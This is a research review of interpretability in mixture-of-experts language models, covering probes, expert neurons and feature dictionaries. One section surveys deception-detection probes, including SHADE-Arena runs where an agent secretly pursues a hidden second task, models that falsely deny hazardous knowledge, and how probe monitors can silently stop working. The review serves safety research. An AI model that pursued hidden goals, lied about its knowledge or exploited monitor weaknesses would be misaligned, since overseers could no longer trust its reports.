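Probes on larger dense models have a lower eventual error and need fewer labels to approach it. The appendix gives MoE errors only at one million labels. A team with a few hundred examples of a new kind of misuse therefore can't tell from it whether a probe on their MoE model would need as many labels as one on a 3-billion-parameter dense model or as few as one on a 35-billion-parameter model.

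### Harm, falsehoods and final answers

Researchers have read several other concepts from MoE models, but without comparing the results to those from a dense model of matched size. This work establishes that probing works in MoE models, but not whether it works as well as in dense models.

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) reports that probes on gpt-oss-20b separated harmful from benign requests with 91 percent accuracy by layer 7 of 24. It is a short announcement of a conference paper, and it mentions neither a comparison with a dense model nor a classifier trained only on the prompts' words. Such a classifier matters because ordinary harmful and harmless prompts often use different words, and probes at an early layer may detect little more than that difference.

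In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They collected 163,016 transcripts, most of which they built by adding a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. They tested the probes on nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. In one test, SHADE-Arena, an agent works on a task for a user while secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

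The linear probe averages separate classifiers from several layers, all reading a single token. On most of the larger models, it came within 0.05 AUROC of three more complex probes. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe reached 0.89, a small neural network reading the same token reached 0.94, and two probes that combined many tokens and layers reached 0.98. Routing is unlikely to explain this gap, because Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is also an MoE model and doesn't show it.

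Accuracy rose with scale in the Qwen3.5 family, but the smallest models are dense and the largest are MoE, so the trend doesn't separate the effect of experts from the effect of size. The linear probe also reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on falsehoods about politically sensitive topics for every model tested except the smallest.

Another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues suggests that the number of active parameters affects how well probes work. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to change its answer. The probes had to tell these changed answers from honest ones. They did worst on the two models with the fewest active parameters, apparently Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano. The most complex probe was nearly perfect on the dense Qwen3.5-9B, which has far fewer total parameters than Nemotron-3 Nano,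 with its about 30 billion. This is weak evidence because the two models come from different developers, but it counts against a general rule that probes perform similarly on MoE models and dense models of about the same total size.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on layers 20 to 60 of DeepSeek-R1 could predict the model's final answer to general-knowledge questions, beating the 28 percent chance level well before the written reasoning began. On harder science questions, the answer became readable much more gradually. These probes learn which tokens to attend to, so they are more flexible than a linear probe on one token. The paper compares question sets rather than architectures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a simpler linear method to predict from the prompt alone whether a model will succeed. Its models include dense Qwen2.5 and mixture-of-experts gpt-oss, but not as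 a matched pair.

A probe can fail on an MoE model for reasons unrelated to the experts. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found severe probe failures in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a dense model. A logistic regression reading activations two-thirds of the way through the model scored 0.84 on lies about the model's own properties, such as whether it is human. The same probe scored 0.13, far worse than guessing, when the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. Another probe, trained on half of the hazardous-knowledge test set and reading activations from a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half. The information was in the activations, but the first probe had learned a direction that didn't generalise to the new kind of lie.

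A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive conversations when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed recorded conversations of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on the activations. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive conversations when the threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it was set to 1 percent. Wu and Wei found that their laws also describe missed detections at low false-alarm rates in dense models. They give no such figures for MoE models, so the equivalent sizes of 13 and 15 billion parameters apply to ranking and may not apply to detection at low false-alarm rates.

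### Why accurate reading does not show causal use

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, regardless of what the model does with that information. Suppose a model writes the same harm signal into both entries of a two-entry residual stream, giving $(1, 1)$ for harmful prompts and $(0, 0)$ for harmless ones. A later block uses only the first entry to determine whether the model refuses. A probe on the second entry is always right, but setting that entry to zero doesn't change the model's behavior. A probe on the first entry is equally accurate, and setting that entry to zero stops the refusals. Only intervening can distinguish the two, and the section on steering describes a real pair of equally accurate probes with different effects.

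In an MoE model, a later expert can use a direction only on tokens that the router sends to it. A direction might therefore affect behaviour on some tokens and not on others, even though a probe reads it equally well on all of them.

gpt-oss-20b shows a gap of this kind. Harm was readable by layer 7, but the model's refusal didn't settle until about layer 20. COAI Research also trained transcoders, feature dictionaries that predict a block's output from its input, and found features active only on harmful prompts. Removing those features eliminated refusals, but adding them to benign prompts, even at high strength, didn't cause any. Refusal evidently requires both these features and something else, which a probe for harmful content can't identify.

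A probe can work as a monitor even if the behaviour doesn't depend on the direction it reads, because a monitor only has to detect the behaviour correctly. But if the developer trains the model further, that direction can change while the behaviour stays the same, and the monitor may stop working unnoticed.

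## Whether neurons inside experts are easier to interpret

The probes in the previous section read the residual stream, where the experts' outputs have already merged. Researchers can also look inside an expert, at the neurons that produce its output. If each of these neurons responded to a single concept, MoE models would be easier to interpret than dense ones, and researchers would have less need for feature dictionaries. Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons come close to this when routing is very sparse. But much of the advantage they measured may come from how they searched for the best neurons.

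### Why sparse routing might reduce superposition

Superposition causes few errors when the features that share a dimension rarely occur together. For example, a network with one hidden number can store two features, A and B, by adding A to that number and subtracting B. If only A is present, with strength 1, the number is 1. The decoder then reads A as 1 and B as −1, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both values are right. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each feature occurs independently in 10 percent of inputs, both occur together in only 1 percent. The neuron that holds the number is polysemantic because it represents both features.

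An MoE layer can instead send inputs with A to one expert and inputs with B to another, and features in different experts can't interfere with each other there. Dedicated neurons also take less compute in an MoE layer. A dense model computes a neuron reserved for a rare concept on every input, even though most inputs don't contain the concept, while an MoE layer skips that neuron whenever it skips the expert.

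The same reasoning suggests that whole experts may be harder to interpret than their neurons. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that features interfere least when they rarely occur together, so training should favour a router that puts unrelated subjects in the same expert. Each neuron in such an expert might respond to one concept while the expert as a whole handles many unrelated ones.

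### Superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on small autoencoders trained on synthetic data. The input is a list of numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each expert compresses the list $x$ to $m$ hidden numbers and tries to rebuild it:

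$$\hat{x}_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i^{\top} W_i\, x + b_i)$$

A router selects $k$ of the $N$ experts and combines their reconstructions as in any MoE layer.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared four models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. One was dense. The others had 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, and 20 experts with 1. Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension. For a dense model this is $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 / m$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden dimensions. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the sum, so the network that stored A and B with weights of 1 and −1 scores 2. Any score above 1 indicates superposition. For an MoE model the measure becomes

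$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $p_i$ describes how much the model uses expert $i$. The dense model had the most features per dimension. The MoE models stayed closer to 1, and their scores fell as the number of experts rose.

The dense model reconstructed its input better than the MoE models at every value of $S$, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. An MoE model may therefore show less superposition partly because it represents fewer features.

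The comparison among the three MoE models has another problem, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_i$ both as the probability that the model uses expert $i$ and as the expert's average gate weight. These are the same when $k = 1$. For larger $k$, the probabilities add up to $k$ but the gate weights still add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would wrongly shrink the score if $p_i$ is the gate weight. The three models select 1, 2 and 5 experts, and their scores fall in that order. If the calculation used gate weights, some of that fall comes from the division by $k$. The comparison between the dense model and the model with 4 experts is unaffected, because that MoE model selects only one expert.

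These four models also provide little evidence about the effect of the routing ratio, which is 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 in the three MoE models. The ratio varies more in a separate set of tiny models with two or three features, where each model selects one expert from one, two or three. In the dense versions, small changes in a feature's importance or rarity could switch it abruptly between having its own dimension, sharing one and being ignored. With more experts, these switches mostly disappeared and the experts showed less superposition. But Chaudhari and colleagues held active parameters fixed, so every added expert also added hidden dimensions. The largest model had six dimensions for three features and hardly needed superposition. The toy results therefore can't separate the effect of sparser routing from the effect of more hidden dimensions.

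Even a clear reduction in superposition would not make single neurons interpretable. For example, an expert with two neurons could store one feature along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and another along $(0.71, -0.71)$. These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge this and use "monosemantic" as shorthand for low superposition. Researchers would need to test individual neurons directly to find out whether they are monosemantic.

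### Sparse probing in real models

Herbst and colleagues ran such a test on six dense and six MoE language models. Their method, k-sparse probing, asks how many neurons a linear probe needs to recognise a concept. In this method, $k$ is the number of neurons and has nothing to do with the number of selected experts. Let $h_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, and let $y$ be 1 for tokens that have the concept and 0 for the rest. Each neuron gets a score for how much its average activation differs between the two groups, and the method keeps the $k$ highest-scoring neurons:

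$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\big|, \qquad S_k = \text{TopK}_k\big(\{a_j\}\big)$$

A logistic regression then learns to predict the concept from those neurons alone. If it predicts well at $k = 1$, a single neuron tracks the concept, but if it predicts well only with dozens of neurons, the concept is spread across many of them.

The 58 concepts are 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX structures such as denominators and subscripts, 20 code structures such as loops and imports, and 10 properties of the text itself, such as containing a digit. None of them concerns truth, harm or intent, so the results aren't direct evidence about the concepts that safety researchers probe for. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. Herbst and colleagues trained the probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4,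 8, 16, 32 and 64. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) and recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags).

They trained probes on every layer of each dense model and on every expert of each MoE model, using only the tokens routed to that expert. They kept the best score for each concept and each $k$.

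The paper plots the F1 scores on axes from 0.80 to 1.00 but doesn't give their values. The MoE models were often close to their best score with a single neuron. The dense models started lower and caught up as $k$ grew, so the gap was widest at $k = 1$. In each pair, the MoE model scored higher on nearly every concept. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many active parameters. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sparse routing, not model size, causes the difference.

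Among the MoE models, scores rose as the routing ratio fell. Mixtral, whose ratio is 0.25, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose ratio is about 0.06, but higher than pythia-12b, the dense model paired with it. The differences between MoE models are modest. Herbst and colleagues plot them on an axis that runs only from 0.90 to 1.00. Mixtral and pythia-12b are also poorly matched, because they come from different developers and Mixtral ran with 8-bit weights.

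### How the search and the filter affect the scores

The score for Qwen3-30B-A3B is the best of 6,144 candidates, compared with a few dozen for a dense model. Each expert's probe is also tested on far fewer tokens, so its score depends more on luck. Herbst and colleagues describe splitting the tokens only into training and test sets, with no third set for choosing the best expert. They therefore seem to have chosen it on the same tokens they used to report its score, which favors experts that scored well by chance.

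The table shows how large this effect could be if the router gives each expert an equal share of the 5,000 tokens. The last column gives the typical best score if every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 90 percent and their scores differed only by chance.

| Model | Routing ratio | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Best accuracy by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.92 |
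| Qwen3-4B | dense | 36 | 1,250 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 0.95 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.063 | 6,144 | 78 | 1.00 |

Luck alone produces the ranking that Herbst and colleagues report, with MoE models above dense ones and models with sparser routing above those with less sparse routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, there would be about an 81 percent chance that at least one of the 6,144 probes got all 78 test tokens right. Luck would also matter most at $k = 1$, where probes are least accurate and scores have the most room to rise.

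The calculation exaggerates the effect. It treats the probes as independent, although many of them share tokens, and it assumes that all experts are equally good at every concept. Experts surely differ, and for a given concept only a few may be good enough to get the top score by luck. Each expert's probe also has fewer training tokens, which puts it at a disadvantage, though a probe that reads one neuron doesn't need many. Luck may not explain the whole gap, but the routing ratio, the number of candidates and the test set size all change together in these models, so the trend can't be credited to the routing ratio alone.

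Filtering the tokens creates a separate problem, because F1 depends on how common the concept is in the sample. The 5,000 tokens are evenly split before filtering, but the tokens that reach one expert may not be, and the paper describes no step to rebalance them. If an expert receives 312 tokens and 280 of them contain a digit, a probe that labels every token as containing a digit, without reading any neuron, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. On an evenly split sample, the same probe would have an F1 of 0.67. Because Herbst and colleagues keep the expert with the highest F1, their search favours experts that receive mostly tokens with the concept.

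Such a probe would score 0.95 at every $k$. Herbst and colleagues read this pattern, a curve that is already high at $k = 1$ and stays flat, as a sign of monosemantic neurons. An uneven sample shows that the router has sorted tokens by the concept, but this is evidence about the router rather than the neurons.

The comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't resolve either problem, because OLMoE still has 32 times as many candidates and still gets filtered tokens. The paper's appendices include more model pairs and a count of how many experts score within 95 percent of the best one on each concept, but no check on the size of the search or on the filter. When Herbst and colleagues measure how specialised each expert's tokens are, they correct for small samples by subtracting the score an expert would get from the same number of randomly drawn tokens, but they don't use a baseline like this for their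 probes.

### What a fair control would be

The easiest check would be to shuffle the concept labels among the tokens that reached each expert and rerun the whole search. Shuffling keeps every sample's size and its share of positive tokens but destroys any link between labels and neurons. The best score on shuffled labels is therefore what search and imbalance produce by themselves. If Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 0.95 on shuffled labels and 0.98 on real ones, only the 0.03 difference would reflect a link between its neurons and the concepts. The same procedure on Qwen3-4B would give a baseline for the dense model.

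Choosing the best layer or expert on one set of tokens and reporting its score on another would stop lucky results from inflating the score. The MoE model would still have more candidates, and so a better chance of containing a really good one. Researchers could also record which tokens each of the 6,144 experts received and train probes on the dense model's neurons with the same 6,144 subsets. The dense model would then have as many candidates, on samples of the same size and balance. If the MoE model still scored higher at $k = 1$, that would be good evidence that its neurons are less polysemantic.

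A stricter test would drop the filter, pool the neurons of all the experts in a layer, treat neurons in unselected experts as inactive, and use all 5,000 tokens. This could reverse the result. Suppose the tokens with a concept are spread evenly over the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so that each expert receives a sixteenth of them. A neuron that detected the concept perfectly within one expert would then have a recall of only 0.06 and an F1 of 0.12. A neuron in a dense model can respond to every token with the concept, so its recall is not limited in this way.

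The right test depends on the purpose. Filtering suits a researcher who knows that an expert ran and wants to know what one of its neurons was doing. A safety team building a monitor wants to catch every occurrence of a concept, so the number of neurons it has to watch across the whole layer matters more. An MoE model's neurons could be easier to interpret individually but harder to use for monitoring.

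### What whole experts respond to

Herbst and colleagues also argue that experts are coherent enough to interpret as units. They had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert in selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. A second language model used each label to pick out text snippets on which the expert had been active, and reached an F1 above 0.8 for most experts. They conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, more than in broad subjects or individual tokens.

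To label each expert, Herbst and colleagues cut 2 million tokens into snippets of 32 and kept the 40 in which the expert contributed most to the residual stream. They used 20 of these to write the label and 10 to test it. But OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so an average expert processed about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. One expert's label, which has an F1 of 0.82, describes rules and statistics in role-playing games. Such games can't make up an eighth of the text, and Herbst and colleagues note that most of the tokens the router sends to this expert are common words such as "and" and "of". The label may be right about when the expert contributes most, but it leaves out most of what the expert processes.

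In a further test, they wrote new prompts to fit an expert's label and checked whether the expert promoted the predicted next word. In most cases the router selected the expert and it was among the layer's eight largest contributors. Only eight experts run, so being among the top eight means little more than being selected. Still, an expert would be selected by chance only 12.5 percent of the time, so the labels do predict routing. The control is less impressive because the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time on prompts written for other experts, while an average expert in OLMoE is left out for 87.5 percent of tokens. The test also estimates each expert's contribution from its output without switching any expert off, so it doesn't show what the model would do without that expert.

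Lasy and colleagues scored labels against a wider range of activity in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Any passage with a token routed to the expert could serve as a positive example, and only 15 percent of the examples were positive. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, compared with 0.67 in the balanced test that Herbst and colleagues used. Labels written with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. On OLMoE, 19 percent of these labels scored zero because they were too narrow. The scorer's instructions were also stricter, so the choice of examples doesn't account for all of the drop from 0.8.

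Lasy and colleagues got better labels, scoring 0.60 and 0.49, by allowing one label to cover several unrelated subjects. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best predict when the router selects an expert. A language model then took passages where a feature was active and compared those where the router selected the expert with those where it didn't. The resulting descriptions are often lists. For example, one expert responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs.

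To measure this variety, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features for each expert and sorted all features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall into one group. Random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. The averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, so experts are more coherent than chance but closer to a random mixture than to a single subject. The method may overstate the variety somewhat, because it assigns each feature to at most one expert. If several experts share a subject, that subject's features are divided among them, and the rest of each expert's 20 come from other subjects.

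Lasy and colleagues also suggest that load balancing makes unrelated subjects share experts. A small training batch may contain only a few subjects, and a penalty for using experts unevenly would then spread each subject over many experts. This explanation seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should contain many subjects.

None of this means that routing ignores meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, compared routing for the same word in 1,000 pairs of sentences, some of which used it in the same sense and some in different senses. They counted the experts selected both times and rescaled the count so that chance overlap gives 0 and full overlap gives 1:

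$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If a pair shares 3 experts, its score is $(3 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25) = 0.35$. In DeepSeek-R1 and both Mixtral models tested, overlap was lower when the two sentences used a word in different senses. The difference was clearest in the middle layers and grew with model size. Since the word is the same in both sentences, the change in routing must come from the context. It might reflect topic more than word sense, because sentences that use a word in the same sense often share a topic.

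The larger effect in DeepSeek-R1 could come from its size, its training, or its number of experts per layer, which is 32 times Mixtral's. Olson and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. They also report that some experts specialise in patterns of reasoning, such as doubting the current plan, but their evidence is a few examples from one task and one layer. Some of the same experts also often processed words such as "reactor" and "microscope".

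In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often and how decisively Mixtral and two smaller MoE models selected each expert on sentiment, general knowledge and mathematics questions. A minority of experts showed a strong preference for a subject, but most showed little. The researchers separately identified experts for which a small change in router score had a large effect on the model's predictions. These experts can overlap with those that preferred a subject, but the two sets aren't the same, so frequent selection on a subject doesn't establish that an expert matters for the answers.

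An expert's label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. It may predict some of the tokens that the router sends to the expert, but it doesn't cover everything that would change if someone switched the expert off. This also applies to safety-associated experts, which a later section discusses. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the router selected one would also raise it for every other subject the expert handles, and in OLMoE an average expert runs on one token in eight.

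## Feature dictionaries and where to place them

Researchers can train a dictionary to find units that are easier to interpret than a model's own neurons or experts. In a dense model, they usually train it on the residual stream or on the feed-forward block's output. In an MoE model, they can also train it on the output of each selected expert, before the layer adds those outputs together. The choice determines how easily they can trace a feature back to an expert.

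### What each position can attribute

In the toy layer from the first section, expert 1 contributed about $(0.37, -0.73)$ after gate weighting and expert 2 about $(0.54, 0.27)$, for a total of about $(0.90, -0.46)$. A simple dictionary for this layer could have two features, each of which reads one of the two numbers and ignores negative values. Only the first feature is active on the summed output, but both are active on expert 2's output alone. The dictionary on the summed output misses that expert 2 wrote along the second direction, because expert 1 cancelled that contribution. However, later blocks receive only the sum, so a dictionary trained on the sum better describes what the layer passed on.

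Researchers can recover some of the attribution afterwards. Before the ReLU, and leaving offsets aside, a feature's activation is the dot product of the layer's output $y$ with the feature's encoder direction $w$. It therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

$$w \cdot y = \sum_{i} g_i\,\big(w \cdot E_i(x)\big)$$

In the toy layer, the first feature gets about 0.37 from expert 1 and 0.54 from expert 2. Calculating this split requires saving every selected expert's output and, on the residual stream, also separating the layers. After 24 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stream combines 192 expert outputs with 24 attention updates and the token's starting vector. The split shows how much an expert contributed to a feature, but not whether the expert detected the concept itself or just amplified what an earlier block had written.

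| Where the dictionary sits | What it can attribute to an expert | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Nothing directly; shares only by separating all earlier updates | Which layer and expert wrote a feature |
| Summed MoE output | Nothing directly; shares within one layer by the calculation above | Contributions that cancelled in the sum |
| Each expert's output | Every feature, to one expert | Whether the contribution survived the sum |

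Training a separate dictionary for each expert can also duplicate features. If twenty experts write the same concept along a shared direction, their dictionaries may contain twenty features for it, with nothing to mark them as the same. A safety team monitoring that concept would first have to find and match all twenty.

### Dictionaries on the residual stream

*Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026, contains 14 groups of residual-stream SAEs for seven models, five dense and two MoE. The SAEs for the dense models have 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with either 50 or 100 active at a time. Each MoE model has one group of SAEs with 16 times as many features as dimensions and 50 active, and another with 64 times as many and 100 active. Because both settings change together, comparing an MoE model's two groups can't separate the effect of width from that of the number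 of active features.

The release allows a well-matched comparison between architectures. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have equally wide streams, and each has an SAE of the same size with 50 features active. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a second such pair. A researcher could run the same text through both models in a pair and compare how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations. *Qwen-Scope* gives no reconstruction figures, reporting only that nearly all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, which never become active. A fair comparison would also have to treat extremely large activations the same way in both architectures, because the Qwen team excluded them from SAE training and they were most common in the two dense Qwen3 models. Any remaining gap could still come from model size, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B.

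Most of the applications in *Qwen-Scope* don't help compare dense and mixture-of-experts models either. A classifier that flags text as toxic if any of a few chosen features is active reached an F1 above 0.90 in English, but *Qwen-Scope* tests it only on the dense Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The experiments on safety training data used Qwen3-8B. Two steering examples, one of which stops a model from switching into Chinese, are each a single case on an unspecified Qwen3 model.

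Only a reinforcement learning experiment covers both dense and mixture-of-experts models. Models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, but too rarely for ordinary training to correct it. The Qwen team found features that become more active during repetition and added their directions to the residual stream to make one answer in each sampled group repetitive, so that training could penalise it. This reduced repetition much more than ordinary reinforcement learning did in the dense models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

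This suggests that features from a residual-stream dictionary can change an MoE model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they work as precisely as in a dense model. Any intervention that made the model repeat itself would have been enough, and *Qwen-Scope* notes that the text doesn't need to be fluent in an example the model learns to avoid. The published test that directly raised and lowered a repetition feature used Qwen3-8B, a dense model. *Qwen-Scope* therefore doesn't show whether dictionaries reconstruct, classify or steer equally well in dense and MoE models.

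The interpretability company Goodfire has also trained dictionaries on the much larger DeepSeek-R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two SAEs, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. The file names in the accompanying release, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, suggest that the SAEs are for layer 37. Goodfire replaced one of the files on 17 April because the original upload was wrong, so results from the earlier file may need checking. Neither *Under the Hood* nor the release page gives a reconstruction score.

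The evidence that these dictionaries capture something useful comes from examples. One feature was active when the model backtracked in its reasoning. Strengthening a feature for division made the model treat "What is 1024 times 2?" as a different calculation. When Goodfire strengthened some features too far, the model returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not seen this in models without reasoning training, and suspects that reasoning training leads a model to detect and correct a confused internal state. But DeepSeek-R1 is also an MoE model, and a strong steering vector can change which experts run, so changes in routing could also explain the result. Steering a dense reasoning model, or steering R1 with its routing held fixed, would help separate the two explanations.

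Olson and colleagues based their claim about reasoning experts on a different SAE for DeepSeek-R1, trained on the vectors that enter the router at layer 7. They collected 200,000 of these vectors while the model worked through 100 steps of a simulated reactor experiment. The dictionary has 28,672 features, or one for about every seven vectors. Training ran for 30,000 steps with 4,096 vectors per step, so it used each vector about 600 times on average. The SAE's features could easily reflect the vocabulary of this one task.

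They looked at tokens on which the same feature was active, such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", and found that the router often sent them to the same few experts. They didn't report how often those experts ran on other tokens, so the overlap may partly reflect experts that ran often throughout the task. A researcher could test the link more directly by calculating how much each active feature raises or lowers each expert's score, because the router's scores come from dot products with the vector that the SAE reconstructs. A feature that often appears alongside an expert but barely affects its score can't be what makes the router select that expert.

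### Dictionaries on the summed output

A dictionary on the summed output covers a single layer's update, without the contributions of attention or earlier layers. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the summed output in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, using small models trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of science text and source code. The dense model had 104 million parameters. The standard MoE model had 364 million and selected 38 of 768 tiny experts for each token.

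They first asked whether the 768 individual numbers in the update were interpretable without a dictionary. A language model described each number from passages where it was large, then rated the description on new passages. To penalise vague descriptions, they also had it rate a description borrowed from another number. If $r$ is the average rating of the right description and $q$ that of the borrowed one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the specificity is

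$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

The standard MoE model had an $r$ of 0.630 and a $q$ of 0.495, for a specificity of 0.268. The dense model had a lower $r$ (0.573) but a much lower $q$ (0.317), so its specificity was higher, at 0.375. Descriptions of the MoE model's numbers fitted their own passages better than the dense model's did, but they also fitted other numbers' passages better. Randomly rotating the axes gave a specificity of 0.289 in the MoE model and 0.375 in the dense one, so the original axes were no easier to interpret than arbitrary directions in either model.

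An SAE on the same vector raised the dense model's specificity from 0.375 to 0.489. Mankash and colleagues didn't train one on the standard MoE model's update, so it isn't clear whether an SAE would help as much there. They did train SAEs on their own design, in which each expert can write to only one number in the stream, so the sum shows which expert wrote what. This model's specificity was 0.523 without an SAE and 0.556 with one, but it predicted text less well than the standard MoE model (a loss of 2.417 compared with 2.220). These scores come from one trained model of each type, and experts with eight neurons each may not behave like those in large models.

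### A separate dictionary for each expert

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained dictionaries on individual experts' outputs in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the fifteenth of 30. The layer selects 8 of 128 routed experts for each token. It also has a shared expert, which they left out. They gave every routed expert a bank of 512 features. When the router selects expert $i$, only that expert's bank is used to approximate its output:

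$$\hat{y}_i = D_i\,\text{TopK}_4\big(\text{ReLU}(C_i u + b_i)\big)$$

Here $C_i$ and $D_i$ are the bank's encoder and decoder. In the SAE version, the input $u$ is the expert's output, which the bank is trained to reconstruct. In the transcoder version, $u$ is the vector $x$ that all the experts receive, and the bank is trained to predict its expert's output from it. Each bank uses at most four features per token, so a token uses up to 32 of the 4,096 features available to it. The layer has 65,536 features in total.

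Bistras and Johnson measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the experts' gate-weighted outputs that a dictionary reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the overall average every time scores 0. They trained the dictionaries on ten million tokens of web text, repeated each run with three random seeds, and tested them all on the same 250,000 tokens.

Their three controls assign the layer's outputs to banks differently. Two choose the bank by the expert's rank for the token, from highest router score to eighth highest. One of these has eight wide banks, which together store as many features as the 128 expert banks, and the other has eight narrow banks, which give each token the same 4,096 candidate features. The third control keeps the 128 banks but reshuffles which expert uses which bank for every text sequence.

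| What determines the bank | Banks and features in each | Explained variance, SAE | Explained variance, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 128 × 512 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide banks | 8 × 8,192 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, narrow banks | 8 × 512 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Shuffled expert | 128 × 512 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The expert banks did best in both versions, and their worst seed beat the best seed of every control. The large gap to the shuffled control is the least informative of these comparisons. A shuffled bank has to represent the outputs of all 128 experts after training on only a sixteenth as many outputs as a rank bank. In the transcoder version, it also has to predict the output of one of the eight selected experts when the input doesn't indicate which one. A rank bank's target expert can in principle be identified from the input, because the input determines how the experts rank.

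The wide rank banks are a tougher control, but they seem to have been far from fully trained. They could match the narrow banks by leaving most of their features unused, so their best possible score can't be lower. But as transcoders they scored 0.347, while the narrow banks scored 0.371. Part of the expert banks' lead over the wide banks may therefore reflect faster learning. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge that their results after 611 training updates measure early progress, and that the wide banks might improve with longer training or their own settings.

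Splitting features by rank also wastes some of them, because an expert that ranks first for one token and fifth for another needs suitable features in two separate banks. A single pool of 65,536 features shared by all the experts' outputs would avoid this duplication, but none of the controls tests it.

The narrow banks store a sixteenth as many features as the expert banks, yet their SAE score is 88 percent as high. One explanation is that experts largely write along shared directions. Another is that each expert's output varies mainly along a few directions of its own, so even four features per expert can capture much of the variation. Counting how many experts use each feature in the narrow banks would help distinguish these explanations.

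The procedure could also have favoured the expert banks, because Bistras and Johnson had consulted the test tokens during earlier development and already knew the expert banks' results when they trained the controls. The expert banks took 10 to 16 percent longer to train than the wide rank banks.

### How much of the gain is arithmetic

Each expert in this Gemma model has 704 neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the output. All of an expert's outputs therefore lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, out of the residual stream's 2,816. A bank that always serves the same expert can keep all its features inside that subspace, but one that serves many experts has to cover more of the stream. A random direction would have only a quarter of its squared length inside any one expert's subspace.

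In the extreme case, an expert with a single neuron would always write along one line, so a bank with one feature could reconstruct its outputs perfectly, even if the neuron responded to fifty unrelated concepts. The perfect score would result from the shape of the expert's output matrix, and we would learn nothing from it about those concepts.

Expert banks may get a second free gain in explained variance, which is measured from the average over all the experts' outputs. Individual experts may have quite different averages, and an expert bank can store its own expert's average in a single feature that is always active. A baseline that predicted each expert's average output on every token would show how much this contributes, but Bistras and Johnson didn't include one.

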